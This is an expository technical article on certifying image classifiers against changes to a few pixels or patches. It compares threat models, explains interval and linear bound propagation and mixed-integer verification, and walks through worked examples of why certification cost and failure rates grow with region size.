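# Certifying Image Classifiers Against Changes to k Pixels, and Why the Cost Grows with the Region

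## Pixel regions, patches and norm balls as threat models

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Small deliberate changes to a picture can turn it into an adversarial example, which the classifier labels differently from the original. Robustness certification is the attempt to rule out adversarial examples by mathematical proof. Every certificate concerns one network, one original image and one set of permitted changes, called the threat model.

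Most certificates cover slight changes to every pixel. A smaller body of work covers arbitrary changes to a few pixels, with the rest left unchanged. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical reason for studying this second case. Someone who wants to fool a camera by altering a real object uses stickers or paint, which cover a small part of the picture but can be any colour.

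### Scores, margins and verdicts

The network takes an image x as a list of numbers. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and the most common test set in this field, an image has 28×28 = 784 pixels, each with one brightness value between 0 and 1. The network computes a score $f_j(x)$ for each label j and outputs the label with the highest score, which we call y. The margin of y over another label j is $f_y(x)-f_j(x)$. If the digit 3 scores 7.1 and the digit 8 scores 5.0, the margin of 3 over 8 is 2.1, and an attacker who wants the network to output 8 has to push that margin below zero.

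Write I(x) for the set of permitted images. The network is locally robust at x if every margin stays positive on the whole set:

$$\min_{j\neq y}\ \min_{z\in I(x)}\ \big(f_y(z)-f_j(z)\big) > 0$$

The claim is local, covering only the images in I(x), so a certificate for one handwritten 3 does not extend to another. The certificate also establishes only that the network's answer is stable. A network may robustly misread a 3 as an 8, so experimenters usually exclude images that the network gets wrong even without an attack.

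A verifier is a program that takes the network, the set and a time limit and tries to decide whether this condition holds. It may prove the condition, or it may find a counterexample, which is a permitted image that the network labels differently. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. The verifier may also stop without a decision, with the verdict "timed out" or "unknown", because time ran out or its method was too coarse. The yearly contest for such tools gives 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for a timeout, an error or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong verdict (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). If two tools disagree, the organisers side with the one that reports a counterexample if and only if its image really fools the network.

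Some papers use verdict labels that can confuse newcomers. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formally checked explanations of network decisions, uses SAT when a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) when none does. The solver is searching for a counterexample, so UNSAT is the desired result.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Both complete and incomplete verifiers are meant to be sound. Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true claim. Typically it encloses all the outputs the network could produce in a larger, simpler shape, and if that shape contains a wrong answer, the verifier cannot tell whether the network would ever produce it. The same paper warns that a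 proof covers only the network as a mathematical function. Rounding on the machine that runs the network can make the deployed version behave differently, and the paper exploits this gap to mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.

Complete verifiers can take too long to finish. Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that exact verification of such networks is NP-hard. Complete verifiers therefore run under a time limit, as other verifiers do. That study allowed 45 seconds of search per query, and 1% of its MNIST instances and 5% of its instances from TaxiNet, a set of runway images, timed out. The limits are longer for attacks on a few pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) allows 1,800 seconds for most of its networks.

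A failure to certify can mean several things, and results tables seldom distinguish them. More time may help after a timeout, while an "unknown" from a coarse method calls for a tighter method. Sometimes the tool rejects the problem without seriously attempting it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that more than half of the inconclusive verdicts came near the 900-second limit, but almost a third came in the first seconds. It takes this as a sign that many verifiers reject a large share of the problems.

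Completeness is also a poor guide to how many cases a tool will settle. *E-Globe* (2026) presents a formally incomplete verifier that handles nearly all instances in practice. Verifiers for few-pixel attacks commonly run a fast incomplete method first and pass the unsettled cases to mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is slow but complete.

### The attacks behind the few-pixel models

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, limited the attack to one pixel but let that pixel change by any amount. Earlier attacks mostly changed every pixel and limited the total strength of the change. The one-pixel search needs only the network's probability for each label. A candidate attack is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates, combines existing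 candidates to produce 400 new ones in each round, and keeps a new candidate only if it does better than the one it would replace. It stops after at most 100 rounds.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, this attack fooled three networks on 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of the images. It succeeded on 64% to 73% of the images in a Kaggle variant of the dataset, but many of those images already contained blurring, clipping or random bad pixels, and the attack ran under looser conditions. On larger photographs from ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 16% of the images by changing one pixel.

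In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies from 2017 to 2026, with targets that include medical scans, traffic signs and face recognition. They criticize the overuse of toy benchmarks and the lack of variety in datasets, so the threat outside the laboratory is less well documented than the list of targets suggests.

Changing several pixels does far more damage than changing one. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network classified 6.0% of the test images correctly when the attacker could change five pixels, and 0.1% when the attacker could change ten. The study also shows why a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. A network trained specifically against sparse changes classified 84.0% of the images correctly under an established 20-pixel attack, but only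 58.0% under the study's new attack with the same number of pixels. Testing with the weaker attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness by at least 26 percentage points, since a still stronger attack may exist.

Patch attacks, in which the attacker covers a connected area of the image as a sticker does, show a similar pattern. Chiang and colleagues re-examined two published defences that clean up an image before classification. They tested them on ImageNet with patches of 42×42 pixels, which cover about 2% of the image. Against an attacker who ignored the cleaning step, 78% of images were classified correctly with one defence and 56% with the other. When the attacker took the cleaning into account, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%. They argued for certificates because a proof also holds against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

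The patch can be simple. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) found that a plain black or white sticker at a well-chosen spot on a street sign can make a classifier give the wrong label with up to 90% confidence. The experiments used Street View pictures rather than stickers on real signs, and tested an academic sign classifier. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), earlier work on physical patches and posters had also tested them almost entirely on academic models, and very few studies had tried them on commercial vehicle systems.

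### Four sets of permitted images

The standard threat model is the L-infinity ball. For an image with v pixels and a number ε, it contains every image in which no pixel has moved by more than ε:

$$B_\infty^{\varepsilon}(x)=\{z\in[0,1]^v : |z_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}$$

The attacker can choose any pixel values within the limit ε, which the analyst sets. The allowed images form a box, a set defined by one interval of values for each pixel. Most verifiers take boxes as input.

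The fixed region is the simplest of the few-pixel models. The analyst names a set S of k pixels, which the attacker may fill freely while all other pixels keep their values:

$$I_S(x)=\{z\in[0,1]^v : z_i=x_i \text{ for every } i\notin S\}$$

This suits damage whose location is known in advance, such as a defective area of a sensor. The fixed region is still a box. Each pixel in S gets the full interval from 0 to 1, and every other pixel gets an interval that contains only its original value. In a toy image with three pixels of values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, an L-infinity ball with ε = 0.1 has the intervals [0.1, 0.3], [0.6, 0.8] and [0.4, 0.6]. A region containing only the middle pixel has the intervals [0.2, 0.2], [0, 1] and [0.5, 0.5]. A verifier for L-infinity balls needs only a lower and an upper limit for each pixel, so it accepts both without modification. Whether it can prove anything about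 intervals as wide as [0, 1] depends on how it computes its bounds, which the next section explains.

In the patch model the analyst fixes only the size, say w×h pixels. The attacker chooses both the position and the content. With $S_\ell$ for the rectangle at position ℓ, the permitted set is a union of fixed regions:

$$P_{w\times h}(x)=\bigcup_{\ell} I_{S_\ell}(x)$$

A certificate therefore requires all of these boxes to pass. Chiang and colleagues certify a trained network by running one box per position through it and keeping the worst margin.

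The t-pixel ball gives the attacker the most freedom in choosing pixels. The analyst fixes a number t, and the attacker picks any t pixels, adjacent or scattered, as well as their values:

$$B_0^{t}(x)=\{z\in[0,1]^v : |\{i : z_i\neq x_i\}|\le t\}=\bigcup_{|S|=t} I_S(x)$$

It is also called the L0 ball, after the L0 norm, which counts the nonzero entries of a list. The union on the right runs over all sets S of exactly t pixels. This includes changes to fewer pixels, because an attacker can leave some pixels of S at their original values. Deng and colleagues write ε for the number of changed pixels, and others write k.

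In a colour image each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. In most of this literature, changing a pixel means changing all three freely, so t = 3 on a colour image lets nine values change. Some attack papers, such as *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025), instead count each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image separately. An attack on t separate values touches at most t pixels, so a certificate for t pixels also covers it, but a certificate for six separate values covers only two whole pixels. Because of this mismatch, Deng and colleagues used the σ-zero attack to filter out vulnerable grayscale images but not colour ones.

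| Threat model | The analyst fixes | The attacker chooses | Boxes for a 28×28 image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball | ε | small changes to all pixels | 1 |
| Fixed region | the k pixels | their values | 1 |
| Patch, 2×2 | the size | position and values | 729 |
| t-pixel ball, t = 4 | t | the pixels and their values | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

### Why the t-pixel ball does not fit in a box

Enclosing the whole t-pixel ball in one box and checking that box cannot certify any useful network. For every pixel, the ball contains one image in which that pixel is 0 and another in which it is 1, so any box around the ball must allow the full interval at every pixel. The only such box is the space of all images, and no useful network gives the same answer on all images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2026) make this point in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* before looking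 for a tighter enclosure.

The underlying problem is that the ball is not convex. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its members. Take t = 1 and an all-black original. One permitted image has a white pixel in the top left corner, and another has a white pixel in the bottom right. Halfway between them lies an image with two grey pixels, which t = 1 forbids. If the image has only three pixels, the ball consists of three line segments that meet at the original for t = 1, and three flat squares for t = 2. In general it is a union of $\binom{v}{t}$ such flat pieces, where $\binom{v}{t}$, read "v choose t", is the number of ways to pick t pixels out of v. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes small changes to every pixel, which give one convex region to verify, from patches and t-pixel attacks, which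 give a family of separate problems for a single image.

The families differ enormously in size. An n×n patch fits into an m×m image at (m − n + 1)² positions. For a 2×2 patch on an MNIST image that is 27² = 729. If the attacker may scatter four changed pixels instead of keeping them together, the number of sets is

$$\binom{784}{4}\approx 1.6\times 10^{10}$$

or about 21 million times as many. For t = 5 there are 2.4 × 10¹² sets and for t = 6 there are 3.2 × 10¹⁴. A verifier that settled a thousand boxes every second would need about six months for one image at t = 4, 77 years at t = 5 and some 10,000 years at t = 6.

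The two threat models also respond differently to a bigger attack. A 5×5 patch has 576 positions, fewer than a 2×2 patch, so larger patches are harder to certify only because each box has more free pixels, 25 instead of four. Increasing t in the t-pixel ball adds free pixels to each box and also creates far more boxes. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) belongs to a line of work that avoids checking every t-pixel set separately by checking larger regions, each of which contains many such sets.

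### How far a certificate carries over

A certificate for a set of images also holds for every subset. A proof for the t-pixel ball therefore covers every patch with at most t pixels, and a proof for patches covers any fixed region that fits inside one of them. Chiang and colleagues point out that a certificate for square patches also covers any shape that fits inside the square, since the attacker may leave part of the square unchanged.

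Nothing carries over in the opposite direction, and L-infinity balls and few-pixel models generally do not contain each other. For example, suppose every pixel in a 10×10 image has the value 0.5, and a toy classifier has a margin of 1 that depends on the pixels through fixed weights. A change of size d to a pixel with weight w then lowers the margin by at most w·d.

A linear classifier might give one pixel a weight of 4 and all others a weight of zero. If every pixel may change by up to 0.1, the margin falls by at most 0.4 and stays positive, so the L-infinity certificate holds. But an attacker who changes the weighted pixel from 0.5 to 0 lowers the margin by 2 and changes the answer.

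If the influence is instead spread evenly, with a weight of 0.2 on each of the 100 pixels, each pixel can lower the margin by at most 0.1, so the classification stays the same under any change to any nine pixels. But a shift of 0.1 in all 100 pixels can lower the margin by 2, so the L-infinity certificate fails. A classifier can therefore be safe under either threat model and unsafe under the other.

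Changing a few scattered pixels can also lower the margin more than changing a patch with more pixels. If two opposite corner pixels each have a weight of 1.2 and the rest have a weight of zero, a 2×2 patch can reach only one of the corners and lowers the margin by at most 0.6. Two separate pixels can reach both corners and lower it by 1.2.

The same gaps appear in real, nonlinear networks. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) searched MNIST images for pixels that can change the answer on their own, and found one out of 784 in an image of a 2 and 47 in an image of a 7. It then looked for attacks on pairs of pixels. Many of the pairs it found contained a pixel that could change the answer alone, but several did not. A certificate for t = 1 therefore does not guarantee robustness for t = 2, even if the analyst excludes every pixel that failed the first test.

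*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) noted that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may withstand one-pixel attacks, and vice versa. The newest figures are consistent with this. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacked five CIFAR-10 networks designed to resist L-infinity-bounded changes. When the attack changed 20 pixels, about 2% of the image, these networks classified between 3.1% and 8.5% of the test images correctly. Two networks trained against sparse changes classified 34.8% and 58.0% correctly under the same attack.

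## Bounding the output over one region, and how the bound loosens as pixels are added

To certify a fixed region of k pixels, an incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the network's margin over the box in which only those pixels vary. The proof succeeds if this bound is above zero.

The estimate has to pass through the network's layers. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds a constant called the bias, and sends the sum z through the ReLU, which returns max(0, z). The last layer has no ReLU and produces the scores.

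### Interval propagation

The method that requires the least computation gives each neuron an interval of possible values. For a sum $z=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$, the lower limit uses each input's lowest value where its weight is positive and its highest value where its weight is negative, and the upper limit uses the reverse. A ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the first layer only the free pixels contribute any width. If S is the region, the interval of a neuron has width

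$$u-l=\sum_{i\in S}|w_i|$$

so each freed pixel widens it by the size of that pixel's weight. An L-infinity ball widens it a little through every pixel. If all 784 weights of a neuron on an MNIST image had the same size, a ball with ε = 8/255 would widen the neuron's interval as much as 25 to 49 fully free pixels would. The lower figure applies if every pixel is already black or white and can move in only one direction.

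Intervals become loose in later layers because they treat the neurons of a layer as independent. A small network worked through by hand in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) shows the effect. It has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both free in [−1, 1], a range chosen to make the arithmetic clearer. Two neurons compute ReLU($x_1+x_2$) and ReLU($x_1-x_2$), and the next layer adds the results. Each neuron can reach 2, so interval propagation gives 4 as the upper limit of the sum. But the first neuron reaches 2 only when both pixels are 1, which makes the second neuron 0, and the sum never exceeds 2.

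### Enclosing an unstable ReLU between two lines

Tighter methods keep track of how each neuron depends on earlier ones, using linear functions. The ReLU is the only obstacle. If its input interval [l, u] lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron is stable: it either passes its input on unchanged or always returns zero, and both are linear. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and the graph of the ReLU has a bend inside the interval. The verifier then replaces it with a line above and a line below:

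$$\alpha z\ \le\ \max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. Its error is largest at the bend, z = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 and the line has the value

$$\frac{-ul}{u-l}$$

The error is 0.5 on [−1, 1] and 1 on [−2, 2]. It also depends on where the interval lies. On [−0.1, 1.9], which is as wide as [−1, 1], the error is only 0.095, because the neuron is active on almost all of that interval.

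*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents a method called CROWN, which sets α = 1 for the lower line when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. The largest error below the graph is then the smaller of u and |l|, which is 1 on [−1, 1]. An earlier method used a lower line parallel to the upper one. Compared with that method, choosing α adaptively raised the certified ε of L-infinity balls by 21% to 26% on the larger ReLU networks tested.

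Singh and colleagues arrived at the same pair of lines in their verifier DeepPoly. Using both lower lines (α = 0 and α = 1) would be tighter, but the number of constraints could then grow very quickly as the analysis moves through the layers, so DeepPoly keeps one lower and one upper constraint per neuron.

### From the margin back to the pixels

Both methods start from the quantity they want to bound and work backwards, a procedure known as backsubstitution. To bound the margin from below, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the layer before, and the same step repeats until only pixels remain. In Singh and colleagues' example this gives

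$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\ \le\ \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)+1+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+1\ =\ x_1+2$$

The upper bound is therefore 3, between the true value of 2 and the interval estimate of 4. The second pixel's terms cancel, which cannot happen when the analysis tracks only an interval for each neuron.

It also helps to bound the margin directly instead of bounding the two scores separately. In the same network, one score is at least 1 and the other is at most 2, so the separate bounds guarantee only that the margin is at least −1. But both scores include the same hidden neuron with the same weight, so its contribution cancels when they are subtracted, and the direct bound shows that the margin is at least 1.

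Once the function depends only on pixels, its minimum over the region has a closed form. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen write it as the value at the original image plus one contribution per free pixel. For a function $c+\sum_i w_i z_i$ and pixel values in [0, 1],

$$\min_{z\in I_S(x)}\Big(c+\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)=c+\sum_i w_i x_i+\sum_{i\in S} d_i,\qquad d_i=\min\big(-w_i x_i,\ w_i(1-x_i)\big)\le 0$$

Each freed pixel adds a term that is negative or zero. A black pixel with a positive weight adds zero because it cannot get darker, while a white pixel with the same weight subtracts its full weight. In a colour image, each freed pixel adds three such terms, one per channel.

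A worked example from Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen shows how quickly freeing pixels can change a neuron's status. The neuron computes $2y_1-3y_2+7y_3$, where each pixel ranges over [−1, 1]. Its value at the original image, (−0.3, 0, 0.65), is 3.95. Freeing the three pixels reduces the neuron's lower limit by 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. With only the first pixel free, the lower limit is 2.55 and the neuron is stable. Freeing the second pixel as well lowers the limit to −0.45, which makes the neuron unstable, and freeing the third lowers it to −12. If the third pixel were freed first, the neuron would be unstable at k = 1.

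This is also why the bound on the margin falls faster than the formula suggests. The formula holds for one fixed linear function, but CROWN and DeepPoly choose the lines from the limits l and u of the hidden neurons, which depend on the region. Freeing a pixel therefore adds that pixel's contribution and also changes the function. Zhang and colleagues make the corresponding point about ε, which appears explicitly in their output bound and implicitly in nearly every coefficient.

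These errors then cause further errors in later layers. Suppose a neuron in the next layer of the two-pixel network takes the sum above and subtracts 2.5. Its true input never exceeds −0.5, so it is always off. But DeepPoly's upper bound of 3 on the sum puts the neuron's input in the interval [−2.5, 0.5], so the verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable, which adds a new error of up to 0.42. According to Das and colleagues, this loss of precision compounds layer by layer, often until the final bounds are too loose to be conclusive.

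### A network that stays robust while its proof fails

A small invented network shows the whole process. It has three pixels in [−1, 1], all 0 in the original image, and two hidden neurons with the inputs

$$z_1=1+x_1+x_2+x_3,\qquad z_2=1+x_1-x_2-x_3$$

The margin is 5 − ReLU($z_1$) − ReLU($z_2$), which is 3 on the original image.

If only $x_1$ is free, the inputs to both neurons lie in [0, 2], so both neurons are stable and linear propagation is exact. The margin equals 3 − 2$x_1$. Its minimum is 1, which is positive, so the region is certified.

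*Two free pixels.* With $x_2$ also free, both inputs lie in [−1, 3] and both neurons are unstable. The upper line for each is ¾(z + 1). Since $z_1+z_2=2+2x_1$, the margin is at least

$$5-\tfrac34(z_1+z_2+2)=2-1.5\,x_1\ \ge\ 0.5$$

The proof still succeeds, with half the reserve.

*Three free pixels.* Both inputs now lie in [−2, 4], and the upper line is ⅔(z + 2). The bound becomes

$$5-\tfrac23(z_1+z_2+4)=1-\tfrac43\,x_1\ \ge\ -\tfrac13$$

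The verifier has to return "unknown", even though the true minimum margin is still 1. When $x_1=1$, the two neurons together output exactly 4 for any values of the other two pixels, and when $x_1$ is smaller, they never output more than 4.

| Free pixels | Input interval of both neurons | Largest error of the upper line | Interval bound on the margin | Linear bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
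| $x_1$ | [0, 2] | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | [−1, 3] | 0.75 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | [−2, 4] | 1.33 | −3 | −0.33 | 1 |

Interval propagation fails to certify the region one pixel earlier than linear propagation does. The attacker gains nothing from the second and third pixels, so both bounds decline only because the methods' approximations get looser.

### Success and time measured on real regions

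GPUPoly, by Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, runs DeepPoly's analysis on a graphics processor with the same precision. It is the incomplete verifier inside CoVerD, the tool for t-pixel balls presented in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*. That paper estimates how GPUPoly copes with a given region size by sampling sets of k pixels and running it on each. For one MNIST network and one image the results were:

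| k | Regions proved | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 94.05% | 16.19 ms |
| 41 | 65.85% | 16.96 ms |

Adding seven pixels raised the time by about 5% and the share of failures almost sixfold, from 5.95% to 34.15%. For an incomplete verifier, the main effect of a larger region is therefore that more proofs fail. The time per successful proof also rises, from about 17 to 26 ms, not counting any time a tool later takes on the regions that failed.

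The decline is also uneven. The success rate can have fallen by at most six percentage points between a very small region and 34 pixels, since it cannot start above 100%, but it fell by 28 points over the next seven pixels. A plausible reason is that all the sampled regions surround the same image and so start from the same margin. Their bounds fall together as k grows, with some spread because some pixels matter more than others, and the success rate drops steeply when most of the bounds cross zero. The paper's appendix plots success against k for several networks, and the rate eventually reaches zero at a region size that varies by network.

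GPUPoly's running time is nearly constant because backsubstitution multiplies the same matrices for any box. For a network with n layers of at most N neurons each, Müller and colleagues report that the analysis takes $O(n^2N^3)$ operations, a bound that doesn't depend on ε or k. An exact solver has no such bound, because extra unstable neurons enlarge its search.

The region can affect GPUPoly's running time in one way, by changing how many neurons the verifier can skip. GPUPoly first makes a quick pass with intervals and then backsubstitutes only for neurons that still look unstable, since a stable ReLU needs no tightening. A larger region leaves fewer neurons to skip, which probably accounts for the small rise from 16.19 to 16.96 ms. Skipping neurons can save much more time than that. On MNIST, Müller and colleagues report a median of 0.54 ms for a convolutional network with 48,000 neurons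 trained to be easy to certify, and 9.06 ms for an ordinarily trained network with only 3,010. A poster on the same system, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, lists networks trained on adversarial examples as an exception to its speed advantage. So the time per check may grow more on a network where many neurons are stable at small k but not at larger k. The two timings above don't rule this out, because they come from a single network and image.

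### Regions that really contain a counterexample

The success rate was 65.85%, but loose bounds may not explain every failure. Some of the remaining 34.15% of regions may contain an image that fools the network, and no sound method can certify such a region.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's example contains such a case. Its second neuron computes $-4y_1+2y_2+3y_3$. The network's output is 8 plus twice the first neuron's ReLU minus the second's, and it must stay at or above zero. With all three pixels free, linear propagation gives a lower bound of −1, while the true minimum is about −0.14. Even a tighter bound could not complete the proof, because the output can be negative. At (−1, 1, 0.7), the first neuron outputs 0, the second outputs 8.1, and the network outputs −0.1.

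That image differs from the original in all three pixels. The same paper proves that the output stays positive if the attacker may change any two. A verifier that uses three-pixel regions to certify the two-pixel ball will therefore fail here, however tight its bounds are, even though the ball is safe. The remedy is a smaller region or a bound that accounts for the limit on changed pixels. In the invented network above, by contrast, an exact solver would have certified the three-pixel region.

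A counterexample in one region also exists in every larger region that includes the pixels it changes, whereas a tighter relaxation may fix a failure caused by loose bounds. The measured curves combine both kinds of failure, and separating them requires either an attack that finds a misclassified image or an exact solver that proves none exists.

### Training method and architecture

Training a network with a verifier's own bounds can make it much easier to certify, because the training pushes the weights towards values that make those bounds tight. Müller and colleagues compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, a much faster hybrid whose precision lies between plain intervals and full CROWN. On three ordinarily trained networks, CROWN-IBP certified none of the L-infinity balls, while GPUPoly certified between 74% and 90% of them. On an MNIST network trained with CROWN-IBP's bounds, the two verifiers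 certified nearly the same number, 9,332 and 9,338 out of 9,820.

Das and colleagues tested two incomplete methods on multi-pixel regions that CoVerD generated for t = 3, some of which contain 100 pixels or more. They ran up to 75,000 regions per image on ten images per network. One method is plain interval propagation, and the other is DeepZ, which the verification toolbox *ERAN* offers alongside DeepPoly and GPUPoly. DeepZ also tracks linear dependence, but encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. The table gives the percentage of regions proved.

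| Training | MNIST, DeepZ | MNIST, intervals | CIFAR-10, DeepZ | CIFAR-10, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9 | 89.4 | 51.1 | 13.1 |
| On adversarial examples (PGD) | 89.4 | 79.5 | 58.1 | 16.2 |
| For several norms at once (CURE) | 43.3 | 30.3 | 95.9 | 83.9 |
| Against patches, medium network | 89.9 | 91.7 | 96.5 | 98.4 |
| Against patches, convolutional | 84.9 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 94.6 |

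Both methods ran on the same regions, so their results are directly comparable. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, DeepZ, which tracks linear dependence, gives almost four times as many proofs as intervals. On the networks trained against patches, intervals usually do slightly better, and on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network they do better by ten points. Chiang and colleagues' patch training, which produced these networks, itself uses interval bounds. DeepZ is also not tighter in every case, because its lower line can fall below zero, while a ReLU's output is never negative.

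Comparing rows is riskier because CoVerD adapts its region sizes to what the verifier can handle, and the networks differ in size as well as in training, so the percentages do not refer to the same k. This may partly explain why ordinary training comes out best on MNIST with DeepZ, but the gap on CIFAR-10 is too wide to dismiss on these grounds alone. Certified training for another threat model does not guarantee that regions will be easier to prove, either. Das and colleagues left out networks trained with SABR and TAPS, two methods for small L-infinity changes, because the verifier could prove far fewer regions for them.

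DeepPoly itself is missing from the table because it was too slow for so many regions. On one MNIST network it took about eight times as long as DeepZ and nine and a half times as long as intervals.

The effect of architecture is less clear. In a fully connected layer, each free pixel widens the interval of every neuron with a nonzero weight on it. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small window of the image. With 3×3 windows, one at each position, a free pixel affects nine positions in the first layer. A 6×6 patch affects 64 of the 784 positions on an MNIST image, whereas 34 scattered pixels can affect up to 306. Convolution should therefore limit the widening at first, especially for patches, although the windows overlap more and more in later layers.

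Measurements are mixed on whether convolutional networks are easier to certify than fully connected ones. On ordinarily trained MNIST networks at ε = 8/255, GPUPoly proved 90% of cases for a convolutional network with 88,000 neurons and 74% for a fully connected one with 3,010. In Das and colleagues' tests, the convolutional network trained against patches had a lower success rate than the medium fully connected one on both datasets and with both methods.

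Networks that are easier to certify tend to be less accurate. Müller and colleagues used two CIFAR-10 networks, each with 230,000 neurons and trained with CROWN-IBP. The one trained for ε = 2/255 classified 7,082 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and the one trained for ε = 8/255 classified 4,540 correctly.

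## Exact verification and the worst-case cost of extra pixels

On the invented three-pixel network, linear propagation gave a lower bound of −1/3 on the margin when all three pixels were free, although the true minimum is 1. A complete verifier finds the true minimum by treating an unstable neuron's on and off states as separate cases, which leaves no approximation error. However, the number of cases can grow exponentially.

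### The region as a mixed-integer program

Verifiers for few-pixel attacks mostly use an encoding from Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Its variables are the free pixels, each between 0 and 1, and the value of every neuron. A stable neuron contributes one linear equation. An unstable neuron with input z in [l, u] and output y needs an extra yes/no variable a:

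$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le u\,a,\quad y\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}$$

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. The solver minimises the margin under all these constraints. If the minimum is positive, the region is proven robust. Otherwise, the minimising pixel values are a counterexample.

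If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the inequalities would describe the triangle between the two lower lines of the ReLU and the upper line that CROWN and DeepPoly use. The problem would then be a linear program, which means minimising a linear function under linear inequalities, and solvers can do this efficiently. The minimum is a valid lower bound on the margin, and the solver computes such bounds throughout its search.

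Tighter limits l and u can reduce the number of yes/no variables, because a neuron that the verifier can show to be stable doesn't need one. Tjeng and colleagues first compute the limits with intervals, then solve linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable. Intervals are already exact in the first layer, since the pixels vary independently.

One of their experiments shows how much loose limits slow the solver. They verified an MNIST network, trained to be easy to certify, for an L-infinity ball with ε = 0.1. The solver explored 1.9 cases per image on average and took 0.08 seconds, after 3.4 seconds of computing limits. In another run, they computed the limits as if every pixel could take any value and imposed the real restriction only afterwards. The verification problem was the same, but the solver explored 650 cases on average and took 56 seconds, and about 0.5% of the images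 reached the time limit of 1,200 seconds. Freeing more pixels of a region widens the limits in the same way, but it also makes the problem itself harder.

### Splitting on neurons

The solver uses branch-and-bound. It computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and if the bound is not positive, it picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It closes a case when its bound is positive or when no image satisfies its constraints. For the three-pixel network, whose margin is 5 − ReLU($z_1$) − ReLU($z_2$), the search goes as follows.

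| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No neuron fixed | −0.33 | Split on neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 off | 1 | Closed |
| Neuron 1 on | −0.33 | Split on neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | 1 | Closed |
| Both on | 1 | Closed |

With neuron 1 off, the margin is 5 − ReLU($z_2$), which is at least 1 because $z_2$ never exceeds 4. With both neurons on, the margin is 3 − 2$x_1$, which is also at least 1. The solver has now proved the region robust. Two neurons allow four on/off combinations, but the solver closed only three cases because one case covered both combinations with neuron 1 off.

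With u unstable neurons there are up to $2^u$ combinations, and the solver must check them all if the bounds rule none out early. At a thousand linear programs per second, 20 unstable neurons would take 17 minutes, 21 would take 35 minutes, and 40 would take 35 years. With a 30-minute limit, the solver would complete the proof for 20 neurons but time out for 21.

This is why timeouts can start suddenly as a region grows. We learn little about the network from a timeout, because one unresolved case is enough to prevent certification, even if the solver has resolved a million others.

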